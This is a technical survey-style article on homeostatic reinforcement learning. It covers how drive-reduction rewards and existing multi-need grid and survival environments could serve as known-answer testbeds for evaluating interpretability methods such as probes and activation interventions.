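# Homeostatic reinforcement learning environments as testbeds for interpretability methods

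## What a homeostatic agent is and why it could test interpretability methods

Homeostatic reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent with a reward that depends on the state of the agent's own simulated body. The body is a short list of numbers, such as energy and hydration, and each has a set point, the value at which the agent has neither too little nor too much. Keramati and Gutkin proposed the idea in 2014, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, to explain how animals learn behaviour that keeps their bodies stable. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals. Its methods are hard to test because, for most networks, nobody has an independent answer to check the results against. The designer of a homeostatic agent has part of that answer, because they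 chose the variables that reward depends on.

### One agent, two needs

In a simple example, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a square grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has two internal variables, energy and hydration, which fall a little with every step and rise when the agent stands on food or water. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey et al., 2022) uses a version with four resources. Each variable has a target level, or set point, of 5 and drops by 0.004 a step, so an agent that started at its set points and never found one of the resources would reach zero on that variable after 1,250 steps. The agent's input is the resources in the three-by-three block of squares around it, plus its own current levels.

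A neural network turns that input into a move. The agent's policy is the rule the network implements for choosing an action in each situation, and training adjusts the network so that the policy earns more reward. The reward for a step is the amount by which it lowers drive, a single number that combines how far all the variables are from their set points. A drink that raises hydration from 3 to 3.5 earns a positive reward, but the same drink at 5 overshoots the set point and earns a negative one. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) makes the same point about food.

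The agent receives a reward at each step. On the way to the water it crosses empty squares while both levels fall, so each step brings a small negative reward, and an agent that considered only the next reward would never set out. The value of an action includes later rewards too. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives the textbook form, which is the total reward expected to follow the action, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Dulberg and colleagues' network outputs four such values, one per move, and after training the agent nearly always takes the move with the highest value.

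In their tests, this network regulated best with γ at 0.5. A reward ten steps away then counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one, compared with about nine tenths at γ = 0.99. The designer can therefore use the discount to form some idea of what to expect inside the network. Training at 0.5 hardly favours long-range planning, so anyone who reported finding it in that network would need to explain why it was there.

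This agent needs no memory to keep track of its own levels, because its input includes them at every step. Without the two gauges, it would need memory to work out its hydration, which it could do from the number of steps since its last drink. In a recurrent network, that memory is the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at each step from the new input and the list's previous values. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents with a hidden state of 512 numbers to survive in ForageWorld, a large world where they must manage food, drink, energy and health.

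Nobody can tell an agent's hydration by looking at 512 numbers, so researchers train a probe, a small model (often just a weighted sum) that predicts a chosen variable from the network's activations, the numbers its units take on at a given moment. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) combines the two methods. Its probes were trained to predict the future moves of a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle, and using the same probes to edit the hidden state made it possible to control what the agent did next.

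### Why a known answer helps

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that standard analyses of the time identified brain regions as responding to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar failures in methods for interpreting neural networks. In the paper's own experiment, BERT, a language model, processed 300 film-review sentences after all its learned weights had been replaced with random ones. A probe on the activations still predicted with some success whether a review was favourable. The paper also cites similar results for sparse autoencoders, which break activations up into many candidate features with only a few active at a time, and for methods that intervene on the network.

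A random network is a good control because it has learned nothing, so a method that reports a learned feature in it must be wrong. But this control catches only that kind of mistake. If a method finds a "thirst feature" in the trained network but not in the random one, the trained network has something the random one lacks. That could be thirst, distance to the lake, or time since the last drink, which all rise and fall together in a small grid world. Checking whether the method named the right one requires a trained network whose contents are known independently of the method.

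The designer of a homeostatic environment knows every variable, its set point and exactly how it affects reward. Because the designer also wrote the code that changes the variables, they can hold hydration at 2, or add a third variable that behaves just like the first two but affects nothing. The designer doesn't know what the network learned in training. It may regulate both variables or neglect one, and it may track hydration in one place, across the whole hidden state, or not at all.

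*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes training several agents in one environment on different reward functions, showing people explanations of each agent's decisions, and checking whether they can identify the agent's goal. The paper uses the goal from training as objective ground truth, which is sensible if the agent learned that goal. If it didn't, an accurate explanation gets marked wrong.

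Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured how often this happens in a setting simpler than a grid world. The agent faces a hidden machine with a handful of states, which changes state as it receives symbols. The agent picks about half the symbols and the rest are random. In one case, the state is whether the count of 1s so far is even, and the agent earns a reward if the count ends even. A recurrent network trained directly to name the state got it right every time, so it was capable of tracking the state. When the same kind of network was trained on reward alone with a weak learning algorithm, it scored no better than random play, and a probe found no trace of the state. On a harder test set, the state could not be recovered from the agent for 86 of 103 machines from one family. Most of those agents also earned poor rewards. High reward without the state was rare, so an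 agent that does well at a task that demands tracking has usually tracked something. But only the reward the agent earned, not the reward the designer intended, is evidence of what the network learned.

Hidden machines like Allchin's already provide a known answer to check a method against, and so does the board game in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where the agent must infer a rule that only the experimenter knows. Homeostatic agents are worth adding because their answer has more parts that a method can get wrong. Several graded quantities matter at different times, the importance of each depends on the others, and the experimenter can include a useless variable that resembles a need. If a method mistakes that variable for a need in a world where everything can be checked, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. Passing is weaker evidence than failing,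 since a method may work on a few hundred units and fail on a network a million times the size.

### Visible, rewarded, regulated, represented

People who write about these agents easily conflate four claims about a variable such as hydration. It may be visible, meaning its level is in the agent's input. It may be rewarded, meaning it enters the reward function. It may be regulated, meaning the agent's behaviour holds it near some value when an experimenter disturbs it. And the network may represent it and use the representation to choose moves.

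An agent's input can include a decoy, which is a variable that affects neither reward nor survival. For example, a designer could add a third gauge, called salt, that falls with time and rises on certain squares. A designer can also do the reverse and reward hydration while leaving its gauge out of the input.

Rewarded variables can go unregulated, and the agent need not even be failing. Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks with motivation*, divided a six-by-six grid into four rooms, one for each of four needs. Each need grows by one per step up to a ceiling and drops to zero when the agent enters the right room, and the agent's reward is the size of the need it has just met. With a high ceiling the best plan is a tour of all four rooms, worth 10/3 of a unit per step. Lower the ceiling to 1 and the tour yields only 2/3, while hopping back and forth between two rooms yields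 1. The best possible agent then leaves two of its four needs unmet for good, although all four are in the reward function. (This reward pays for relief and never charges for the build-up, so drive reduction need not have the same optimum.)

The same experiment also produced the more ordinary kind of neglect. Shuvaev and colleagues removed the needs from the network's input and retrained it at 41 different ceilings. The tour was still possible, and was the best plan in three quarters of those runs, but only one of the 41 networks learned it. Most of the others ended up using only two rooms.

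A variable can return to its set point without the network using a representation of it. Suppose the lake fills hydration exactly to its set point, and the agent has learned a fixed loop that passes the lake every 200 steps. If some hydration is then drained, the next pass restores it. A test that checks only whether the level recovers would count this as regulation, but the network only needs to follow a route. We can tell because the agent returns no sooner when its hydration is lower. If hydration is one of the network's inputs, the first layers will probably still carry its value, so a probe can find it there even though it has no effect on the agent's moves.

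Hayes (2026), *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, comes closest to a published case. The agents forage on a seven-by-seven grid for up to 40 steps while avoiding threats, and their input includes an energy gauge. They are rewarded for eating, not for their energy level, though an episode ends if energy runs out. Probes detected moments of low energy with a score of about 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was still 0.89 for the network's core activity after Hayes removed the features that carried energy explicitly. When Hayes neutralised the energy reading in the trained agents' input, the share of episodes that ended in full success, meaning all the food gathered safely and without wasted attempts to eat, fell by 0.008. Zeroing the food-contact sensor cut that share by 0.373.

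Energy was easy to read from the network, yet the agent hardly needed its energy gauge. The network may have carried the information without using it, or it may have kept a second estimate, based on the meals and steps already taken, and relied on that when the gauge was gone. Energy may also have rarely mattered in such short episodes, since it was low in only about a tenth of the moments Hayes sampled. Changing the input can't distinguish these explanations. That requires changing the activations themselves, in an environment where low energy changes the best move.

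### The order of work, and how much of it exists

Each claim can hold without the next, so the order of work matters. The designer first chooses the reward, then an environment, then the internal variables, including decoys. After training, the experimenter disturbs each variable and checks whether the agent restores it. Only then is it worth applying probes and other methods to the network, intervening on whatever they find, and scoring the methods. The behavioural check is the step most likely to be skipped, and it matters most to the score. If the agent never learned to regulate hydration, a method that reports no use of hydration is right, but a marking scheme copied from the reward function would mark it wrong.

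Published work covers the early steps fairly well. Keramati and Gutkin introduced the theory of the reward, and environments exist at several levels of difficulty, from Dulberg and colleagues' grid to ForageWorld and *EVAAA*, a virtual world built around an agent's physiological needs. Dulberg and colleagues also did part of the behavioural check. They trained agents with a range of set points and found that the levels settled close to them. In a separate experiment, they clamped one level to see how the other three changed. They did not examine the networks' internals. Yoshida (2025) studied the behaviour of a homeostatic agent with a recurrent policy network, which would be a good subject for interpretability methods.

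There is little evidence on whether an agent's needs can be decoded from its network. Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded their agents' position from the hidden state, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, but reported no such result for food or drink. Position decoding also fell to chance without an extra training objective that had the network predict the agent's position. Shuvaev and colleagues examined individual recurrent units and found two groups that respond to good and bad outcomes. However, they used a conditioning task in which motivation was a fixed input for each trial and the agent had no level to maintain. Hayes remains the closest match, with a single need and no set point.

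Researchers have also intervened on the activations of reinforcement learning agents, including in the Sokoban work. *Searching for Goals* tried to find and redirect the goals of a small agent in an open-ended toy world, and concluded that the agent had partly redirectable reflexes but no long-range reasoning towards goals that could be redirected. None of this work used a homeostatic reward. *Pando* (2026) tests interpretability methods on models with a planted decision rule, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a benchmark that scores such methods on homeostatic agents.

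## Choosing the reward: how drive reduction defines what the agent should regulate

The reward function is the first part of the known answer that the designer writes down. It defines which internal variables matter, which value of each is best, and how errors in one are weighted against errors in another. However, the level at which an agent keeps a variable can differ from its set point for good reasons, and some rewards that produce homeostatic behaviour have no set point.

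### The drive function

Keramati and Gutkin calculate drive by raising the size of each error to a power, adding up the results and taking a root of the total:

D = (|e₁|ⁿ + |e₂|ⁿ + … + |e_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

N is the number of internal variables. The error eᵢ is the set point of variable i minus its current value. The vertical bars drop the sign, so a level one unit too high adds as much drive as a level one unit too low. The designer picks the power n and the root m. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, the reward for that step is

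rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper uses n for the power and m for the root, while the 2025 overview by Yoshida and colleagues swaps the letters. The overview's condition m > n > 1 is therefore the same as the 2014 paper's n > m > 1. The 2014 paper also describes n = m = 1 as Euclidean distance, but that case gives the sum of the absolute errors. Euclidean distance requires n = m = 2.

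Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2, which makes drive the square root of the summed fourth powers of the errors. Their four set points are all 5. If only food is low, at 3, its error is 2 and drive is √16 = 4. Eating one unit lowers the error to 1 and drive to 1, for a reward of 3. A second unit reaches the set point and gives a reward of 1, and a third overshoots and gives a reward of −1. If food starts at 2 instead of 3, the first unit gives a reward of 5.

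So the same meal gives a larger reward to a hungrier agent, and each further unit of food gives a smaller reward than the one before. The second property makes the agent risk-averse. For example, a guaranteed unit of food gives a reward of 3, while a coin toss between two units and nothing gives 2 on average. Keramati and Gutkin show that both properties hold for n > m > 1 as long as levels stay below their set points. They wanted these properties because animals behave the same way. Rats, for instance, work harder for food the longer they have gone without it.

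### How one need changes the reward for another

If water is also low, at 2, drive is √(16 + 81), or about 9.85, and the same meal reduces it to √(1 + 81), or about 9.06. The reward for the meal falls from 3 to about 0.79, although the agent is as hungry as before. A unit of water would give a reward of 4.19.

Keramati and Gutkin count this among the theory's successes, since calcium deprivation, for instance, reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) derived the same effect for a Euclidean drive and found that it also applies to punishments. In the example, eating past the set point from 5 to 6 carries a penalty of 1 when every other variable is at its set point, but only 0.06 when water is at 2. A thirsty agent therefore has little reason to control its food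 level carefully, so researchers who disturb one variable to see whether the agent corrects it should record the levels of the others.

The interaction comes from the root. With m = 1 there is no root, so each need adds its own term separately. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) uses such a drive, a plain sum of squares. The table compares the reward for one unit of food or water under three drives, with food at 3 in every row and water at 2 where it is low.

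| One unit of | Root of summed fourth powers (n = 4, m = 2) | Sum of squares (n = 2, m = 1) | Euclidean distance (n = 2, m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, when only food is low | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Food, when water is low too | 0.79 | 3 | 0.44 |
| Water, when both are low | 4.19 | 5 | 0.78 |

The first two drives are equal when only one need deviates from its setpoint, because the square root of a fourth power is a square. A designer can therefore train two agents whose rewards are the same for each need on its own and differ only in whether the needs interact. This pair would be useful for testing a method meant to separate variables.

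With the interacting drive, the benefit of eating depends on hydration. A unit in the network that tracks this benefit will respond to both food and water, so a method that reports both responses is correct. The reward also doesn't require the network to store the two errors separately. The network could choose good actions using total drive or the expected drive reduction from each resource. A fair evaluation would therefore accept the individual errors or quantities computed from them, and evaluators should list the acceptable quantities before running the method.

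Because the reward compares two successive steps, a network may benefit from tracking the change in a level as well as the level itself. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) trained recurrent agents to choose among three food sources, only one of which held food at any time. The food occasionally moved, and the agent could tell only from its energy level whether it had eaten. Agents given the last four energy readings did better than those given only the latest one. If an interpretability method found "energy has just risen" in such a network, the finding could well be correct.

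The interaction may also be hard to see in an agent's moves. An outcome with a smaller sum always has a smaller root, so when outcomes are certain and only the next step counts, taking the root never changes which outcome is best. It does change the relative weight of gains at different times. Dulberg and colleagues' network outputs values, so an accurate network of that kind would show the interaction in its outputs. A network that outputs only moves may need much less of the interaction.

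Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues clamped one of the agent's four levels at 20, four times its set point. The agent with a single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover. A modular agent, which added up action values from a separate network for each need, kept those three stable. They present this as robustness to a situation outside the agent's experience, but the clamp also changed the reward. The clamped level's error of 15 adds 50,625 under the square root in the drive formula, so a meal that raises food from 3 to 4 gives a reward of about 0.03 instead of 3. In the modular agent, each network's reward depended on one need alone, so the same meal still gave the food network 3. Either the unfamiliar input or the smaller reward could explain the single network's failure, and the experiment can't separate them because the agents were still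 learning. Stopping training before the clamp would let an experimenter study what the network has already learned.

### Why maximizing this reward favours the set points

The agent maximizes its return, the discounted sum of its rewards. Replacing each reward with a difference in drive gives

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ comes in with a minus sign at the end of the first step, and with a plus sign and a factor γ at the start of the second, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The same happens to every later drive:

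G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its drive at the start. As long as γ is below 1, the factor 1 − γ is positive, so the policy with the largest return is the one with the smallest sum in the second bracket, which is the discounted total of future drive. Maximizing reward is therefore the same problem as minimizing deviation, which is what Keramati and Gutkin set out to prove.

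The weights on the later drives, (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ and so on, add up to 1, so the return is the starting drive minus a weighted average of all later drives. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the average extends. The next step gets half the weight at γ = 0.5 but only a hundredth at γ = 0.99.

Keramati and Gutkin proved this for agents that start at a given point and finish at the set point, where drive is zero. Laurencon and colleagues object that in the 2014 model the body doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so an agent could reach the set point once and then stop. They proved a continuous-time version for bodies that keep changing, over an unlimited future and with variables that stay within bounds. Their version uses the factor −ln γ instead of 1 − γ, and the two are nearly equal at γ = 0.99.

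Most training runs fall between these cases, since episodes end after a fixed number of steps with the agent at whatever level it has reached. Metoyer, who needed the result for an experiment in which agents could reset their own needs, keeps the final drive in the formula. For an episode of T steps,

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_(T−1)) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

Unlike the earlier drives, the final drive D_T is not scaled down by a factor of 1 − γ. In a 40-step episode with γ = 0.99, it has about two thirds of the total weight, and the 39 drives before it share the remaining third. Most of the agent's return then depends on ending with a low drive, so a sensible policy might neglect a need until near the end. In a 1,000-step episode, the final drive has less than a hundredth of a percent of the weight. The designer can avoid the problem with long episodes or a lower γ.

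Without discounting, at γ = 1, the middle term vanishes altogether:

G = D₀ − D_T

This is a telescoping sum, so the intermediate drives cancel and regulation along the way adds nothing to the total reward. Suppose two agents start and finish with food at 5. One keeps it there throughout, while the other lets it fall to 1, where drive is 16, and refills just before the end. Both earn a total of zero. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk with a fixed start and finish, where the ups and downs always add up to the same net change in height.

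An undiscounted agent might still regulate. When Keramati and Gutkin simulated a simple learner with one variable and γ = 1, it avoided extreme deviations over a million trials. Their general explanation for such behaviour is that the learner starts by wandering at random, so it usually turns back before going far. By then it has been punished for moving away and is less likely to do so again. But this regulation depends on how the agent learned, so the designer could not use the reward alone to mark a method wrong for finding no regulation in an undiscounted agent.

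Since drive is never negative, the formula also caps the return at D₀. Dulberg and colleagues started their agents at 0.5 on all four levels, which is a drive of 40.5, so the undiscounted rewards over 30,000 steps can't add up to more than 40.5. An agent that started at its set points could get a total of at most zero, so a total reward near zero is compatible with perfect regulation. Dulberg and colleagues measured regulation directly by adding up the sizes of the four errors at each step and averaging over the second half of training, which is also the better measure for a benchmark.

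### The set point and the level the agent keeps

The proof concerns the best possible policy in a given world. It doesn't imply that this policy will keep each level at its set point, which may be impossible when food and water are in opposite corners. The levels of Dulberg and colleagues' agents settled slightly below their set points, and the paper suggests that this was due to how far below the set points they had started.

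Deviating from the set point is sometimes good planning. Suppose food falls by 0.004 a step, every other need is at its set point, and the agent faces a 500-step trip without food. If it leaves with food at the set point of 5, it arrives at 3, and its drive averages about 1.33 on the way. If it first fills up to 6, it arrives at 4 and averages about 0.33. With a γ close to 1, this agent should overfill before a long trip. With a γ of 0.5 it should not, because overfilling raises drive now and the benefit comes hundreds of steps later. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes agents that minimized a mix of homeostatic error and movement cost. When resources were sparse, these agents planned ahead, for example by stocking up.

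Extra reward terms can also shift the target. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a fixed bonus T for eating tasty food, whatever the agent's energy level. With a squared error, a bonus of T on a meal of size K has the same effect on that meal's reward as raising the set point by T/(2K). If the set point is 5 and a one-unit meal carries a bonus of 2, the agent will eat as though its set point were 6. In their simulation, agents given tasty food settled above the set point, while agents given ordinary food settled at it. Designers often add a bonus like this to speed up learning, and it shifts the agent's known target by an amount they can calculate.

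Yoshida gave a small penalty for every action except resting, to make the behaviour easier to follow. An agent under such a penalty may leave a small error uncorrected because the penalty for acting exceeds the reward for correcting the error. Yoshida also multiplied the drive reduction by 100, so this effect was probably slight, but a designer who copies the penalty without the multiplier could get a noticeably different agent.

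A designer who sets a target therefore knows only the value at which the variable contributes no drive and the direction in which the reward favours moving it when everything else is equal. Researchers still need to measure the level the agent holds in practice.

### What other rewards leave unknown

Several other rewards can produce agents that look after themselves. They differ in how much the designer can claim to know, before training, about what the agent should regulate.

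| Reward at each step | Which variables are known to matter | What is known about their target values |
|---|---|---|
| Drive before minus drive after | All those in the drive function | The set point of each |
| Minus the current drive | All those in the drive function | The set point of each |
| A payment while a level is above a threshold | Those with a threshold | A lower limit only |
| A payment for staying alive | Those that can end the episode in the time available | The fatal limits only |

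Penalizing current drive is the alternative most similar to drive reduction. The two have the same best policy in an endless run with γ below 1 because, by the formula above, the drive-reduction return equals the starting drive plus (1 − γ) times the penalty return. In their overview, Yoshida and colleagues mention a link to reward shaping, a standard way of adding terms to a reward to speed up learning without changing the best policy. In finite episodes, the penalty has the advantage of discouraging deviation at every step, with or without discounting.

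The two networks' value estimates would differ, however. Under drive reduction, a hungry agent next to food has a positive expected return, because eating will reduce its drive. Under the penalty, its expected return is at most zero, because no reward is ever positive. A researcher looking for a signal that the agent's situation is good could find it high in one agent and low in the other, even though both are in the same square and about to make the same move.

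The two rewards also create different incentives around dying. If the episode ends when a level runs out, an agent that receives a penalty at every step can avoid further penalties by dying. A drive-reduction agent whose drive stays at 4 earns zero at each step, the same as a dead one, and by the time it dies it has already received the negative rewards for its decline. It may still gain from dying early if its drive is about to rise, but not if its drive would stay constant. Designers who use the per-step penalty usually need to add a penalty for dying or a bonus for living, and that extra term becomes part of the ground truth that an interpretability method should recover.

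With a threshold reward, such as ForageWorld's, the designer knows which variables matter but not the levels at which the agent will keep them. If the agent gets a fixed reward whenever its energy is above 2, it gets the same reward at 3 as at 9. A careful agent will keep some margin above the threshold, whose size depends on how fast energy falls and how far away the food is. If an interpretability method reports a target of 7, a tester can't judge from the reward alone whether that is right. The tester also shouldn't expect the agent to lower its energy after someone raises it. The network may not track energy precisely, since a rough estimate of the time left before crossing the threshold could be enough.

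Rewarding survival alone leaves still more to find out, because the values at which the agent stabilizes depend on the whole environment. If a level can only drift downwards, for example, the safest value is probably well above the middle of the survivable range. Yoshida (2018) derived a single reward from the aim of surviving, and agents trained on it learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilize their essential variables. This reward may be closer to biology than a set point is. The review *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control* describes homeostatic control as keeping internal states within the bounds compatible with survival.

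A survival reward can also leave out a variable that the designer meant to include. If episodes in the grid world last 1,000 steps, an agent that starts fully hydrated can't run out of water before the end, so it has no reason to drink. Hydration would then be an accidental decoy, and a method that reported it as a need would be wrong.

Some older models reward a meal in proportion to its size multiplied by the agent's deprivation. Keramati and Gutkin show that this is a linear approximation to drive reduction, so the two rewards nearly agree for small meals but can differ widely for large ones. Suppose drive is the squared distance from a set point of 5 and the agent's food level is 3. A four-unit meal raises the level to 7, which is as far from the set point as before, so drive reduction gives a reward of 0, while the linear version gives 16. Rewards of this kind may also never penalize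 the agent for letting a need build up, as with the reward Shuvaev and colleagues used in their four-room grid. The designer can name the variables in such a reward, but the reward may not give the agent a reason to hold them steady.

In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021), Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues compared some of these options by training simulated bodies with low-level continuous motor control on several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies. The difference in drive worked best. *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), by much the same team, introduced two benchmark environments and reached the same conclusion. It appears to be the latest direct comparison as of December 2026, and no independent group seems to have repeated it.

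Both papers support drive reduction as a default for getting an agent to regulate at all, but they don't address whether the resulting network is easier to interpret. When an alternative reward has the same best policy, as the penalty on current drive can, any advantage of drive reduction must come from how the agents learned or how their episodes ended, so it could change with a different training algorithm.

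## Choosing an environment: what existing survival and multi-need worlds expose

The environment determines how often the levels in the reward matter. If food is always one step away, a network can earn nearly all its reward without keeping track of hunger, and a method that finds no hunger signal in it may be right. The environment must also let the experimenter change one level while leaving the others alone, record the network's activations together with the true levels, and train enough agents to tell a general result from a quirk of one network.

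Six published environments are close enough to consider. They range from a grid that an agent can learn in 30,000 steps to a survival game that takes 3 billion steps.

### Small grids and agents without memory

The four-resource grid of Dulberg and colleagues takes the least compute to run. Each resource is densest in one corner and thins out along a bell curve, so only about 1% of the peak amount remains three squares away. When the agent steps onto a square, each of its levels rises by the amount of the matching resource there, and the supply never runs out. The levels are independent, since eating food changes only the food level. The network takes 40 numbers as input, made up of the agent's four levels and the amount of each resource on the nine squares it can see.

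The single-network agent has 1.09 million parameters, about what two hidden layers of 1,024 units would require. The modular agent splits roughly the same number among four networks, one for each need, each of which receives the full input.

Both agents learned to regulate their needs within a single life of 30,000 steps. The single-network agent overshot its set points before settling, and it did better with a long initial period of random moves. The modular agent settled sooner, and with almost no random moves it did at least as well as the best single-network agents did with thousands. Dulberg and colleagues suspect that each need's network takes the agent to places the other networks would not have, so the agent does not have to explore deliberately.

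The modular agent is useful for testing interpretability methods because the designer knows which network learned from which need. A method for locating hunger should find it in the food network. If a method also finds hydration there, the result may still be correct. In the middle of the map, the agent sees almost nothing of any resource, and a high hydration level can help the food network infer that the agent recently came from the water corner. To remove this ambiguity, a designer could retrain the food network without the other three gauges.

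The needs in this grid are too easy to meet. Neighbouring corners are ten moves apart, so a tour of all four takes 40 moves. At a loss of 0.004 a step, that lowers each level by only 0.16. An agent that tours regularly will rarely be far from its set points, so recordings of its normal behaviour will contain few examples of real hunger. A probe trained on them could fail for lack of data even if the network encodes hunger. Raising the loss to 0.05 a step would make the same tour lower each level by 2. Starting test episodes at random levels would also help. As with the clamp test, the experimenter should stop training before recording anything.

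The Four Demands grid of Shuvaev and colleagues is smaller still and has no set points. It has four rooms, and each need grows until the agent enters the right room. If the ceiling on the needs is high, an agent that stays in one room averages a reward of only 1/2 per step, while one that alternates between two rooms averages 1 and one that tours all four averages 10/3. The tour takes 12 steps, three in each room. The first step into a room yields a reward of 9 because the agent left that room nine steps ago, and the next two yield 0 and 1.

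The network received the agent's position as 36 numbers, one for each square, plus the four needs. It had three hidden layers of 100 units and trained for 400,000 steps. Networks with the need signal behaved roughly as the arithmetic predicts. They toured when the ceiling was high and hopped between two rooms when it was low. For ceilings between about 1.7 and 3, they hopped but waited an extra step in one room. Networks without the need signal often did no better than a random walk.

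The comparison shows that seeing their needs helped the successful networks learn, but it doesn't show that they act on those needs. The tour can follow a ring of 12 different squares, so a network that has learned the tour could choose every move from position alone. On that ring, position also fixes the size of every need, so a probe that appears to find thirst may have found the agent's location. A designer who wanted to use this grid would have to reset needs at random during the run to break the link between need and position.

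Because this world is so small, the designer can solve it exactly. It has 36 squares and, with a ceiling of 10, 11 possible values for each of the four needs, which makes about 527,000 combinations. A computer can work out the best move in each. The designer can then find the situations where changing a single need changes the best move, and test the network there. The ceilings also control which needs take priority. To model addiction, Shuvaev and colleagues gave three needs a ceiling of 1 and the fourth a ceiling of 10. The network learned to spend five steps in another room while the fourth need built up, and then go and satisfy it.

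A known target is of limited use if the agents never learn to stay within it. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) presents a set of grid worlds for testing AI safety. In some of them, the agent has food and drink levels, each with a lower and an upper threshold. The agent loses points while a level is outside its thresholds and gains points for eating and drinking. It can see its levels, and it moves in an area of only five squares by five. Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms with three network designs each, running every combination 100 times for about a million steps per run.

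In the world with food alone, Pihlakas's hand-written rule scored 8.20 on average, and a randomly moving agent scored −90.75. The best of the nine learned agents scored −90.68 when the layout changed between episodes. With both food and drink, none of the nine beat random play. A fixed layout helped somewhat, but the best score with food alone was still −72.91.

When the only aim was to eat, the agents trained with deep Q-learning, the method Dulberg and colleagues used, scored within 0.04 points of the hand-written rule, so finding food was not the obstacle. The number of needs probably wasn't either, since Dulberg's networks learned to regulate four levels in far fewer steps. The reward function seems a more likely cause, because it rewards eating and penalizes a level only once it has left the safe range. However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, and the total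 scores don't show whether the agents starved or overate.

These agents could be useful as a negative control. Their reward penalizes hunger but they fail to prevent it, so a method that describes them as keeping food in a safe range is wrong. For a positive control, a designer could train a network to copy the hand-written rule, and would then know which procedure the network's moves follow, though not how the network computes it. Pihlakas also saw cases in which deep Q-learning did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%, so it makes sense to train many networks and check each one.

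Some versions add gold and silver coins, which have no upper limit. A tester could use them to check whether a method can distinguish a need, which the agent can overfill, from something it should simply collect. The software lets the designer choose the objects, the agent's observations and the parts of the score, so adding a decoy gauge should take little new code.

### Agents that have to remember

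None of the networks so far has a memory, which makes them easier to study but also means that any level a method finds could be a copy of the current input. A recurrent agent is a harder test because it can also hold a level in memory.

Yoshida's agent has the simplest body of the six, with one energy level and a set point of 0. At each step it either rests or tries one of three food sources. Energy falls by 0.05 a step, and a meal adds 0.12. The agent dies if its energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. The source that currently holds food delivers a meal on 90% of tries, and the food has a 1% chance of moving at each step.

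With these numbers, the agent has to keep its energy from falling too low or rising too high. If it starts at the set point and never eats, it dies after 20 steps. If it finds the right source and eats at every opportunity, it gains 0.058 a step on average and dies of overeating after about 17 steps. To keep its energy steady, it has to try the right source a little under half the time. The agent therefore has to use its energy level to decide whether to eat or rest, and its memory to decide which source to try.

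This makes the task good for checking whether a method can separate two quantities with different roles. The environment stores both the energy level and the location of the food. But the agent can't know that the food has moved until a few tries have failed, so it would be unfair to expect the network to represent the true location. A better standard is the probability that each source holds food, given what the agent has tried and received, which the designer can calculate exactly from the rules above.

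Episodes last up to 2,000 steps, in which the food moves about 20 times. Yoshida's recurrent agents, whose input included their previous action, learned to follow the food and survived much longer than a simpler agent that received only its current energy level. The simpler agent survived only when the food happened to stay in one source. A comparison agent that also received its latest reward learned more efficiently than the others.

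With only one need, the task can't test whether a method confuses hunger with thirst. A designer could add a need for water and three sources of it while keeping the task small. They could also remove the energy reading from the input. The agent would then need another sign that it had eaten, such as a signal at each meal, and would have to keep its own running count.

ForageWorld involves the same kind of memory in a much busier world. Simmons-Edler and colleagues built it by modifying Craftax, a fast two-dimensional survival game for training agents. They propose it partly as a way to test techniques for analysing brains, because researchers can record everything in a simulated agent. Each episode generates a new map of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. Food comes from cows, which wander away from fixed points and disappear when the agent eats them.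 The lakes never run dry. Predators appear near the food and chase the agent when they see it.

The agent's input includes its health, food, drink and energy, but these variables are coupled. Starvation and extreme thirst reduce health, and the agent dies when health reaches zero. Sleep restores energy and can also restore health. An experimenter who drains an agent's food and waits may therefore be testing its response to low health as well as to low food.

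The reward is 0.5 a step when all four levels are above 5, and 0.2 less for each level below. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it as positive only if all four are above the threshold, but by their formula an agent with two unmet needs still earns 0.1. The difference affects what an interpretability method should find. Under the formula, raising one level above the threshold adds 0.2 whatever the other levels are. If the agent earned nothing unless all four were high, the value of a drink would depend on whether the agent was also hungry.

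Energy can't stay above its threshold because the agent can sleep only when energy is below half its maximum. Trained agents slept on about 26% of steps, drank on 3.4% and ate on about 1%. A finding that low energy leads to sleep in such an agent would partly reflect the game's rule about when sleep is allowed. It would be more informative to study when the agent chooses to sleep once it can.

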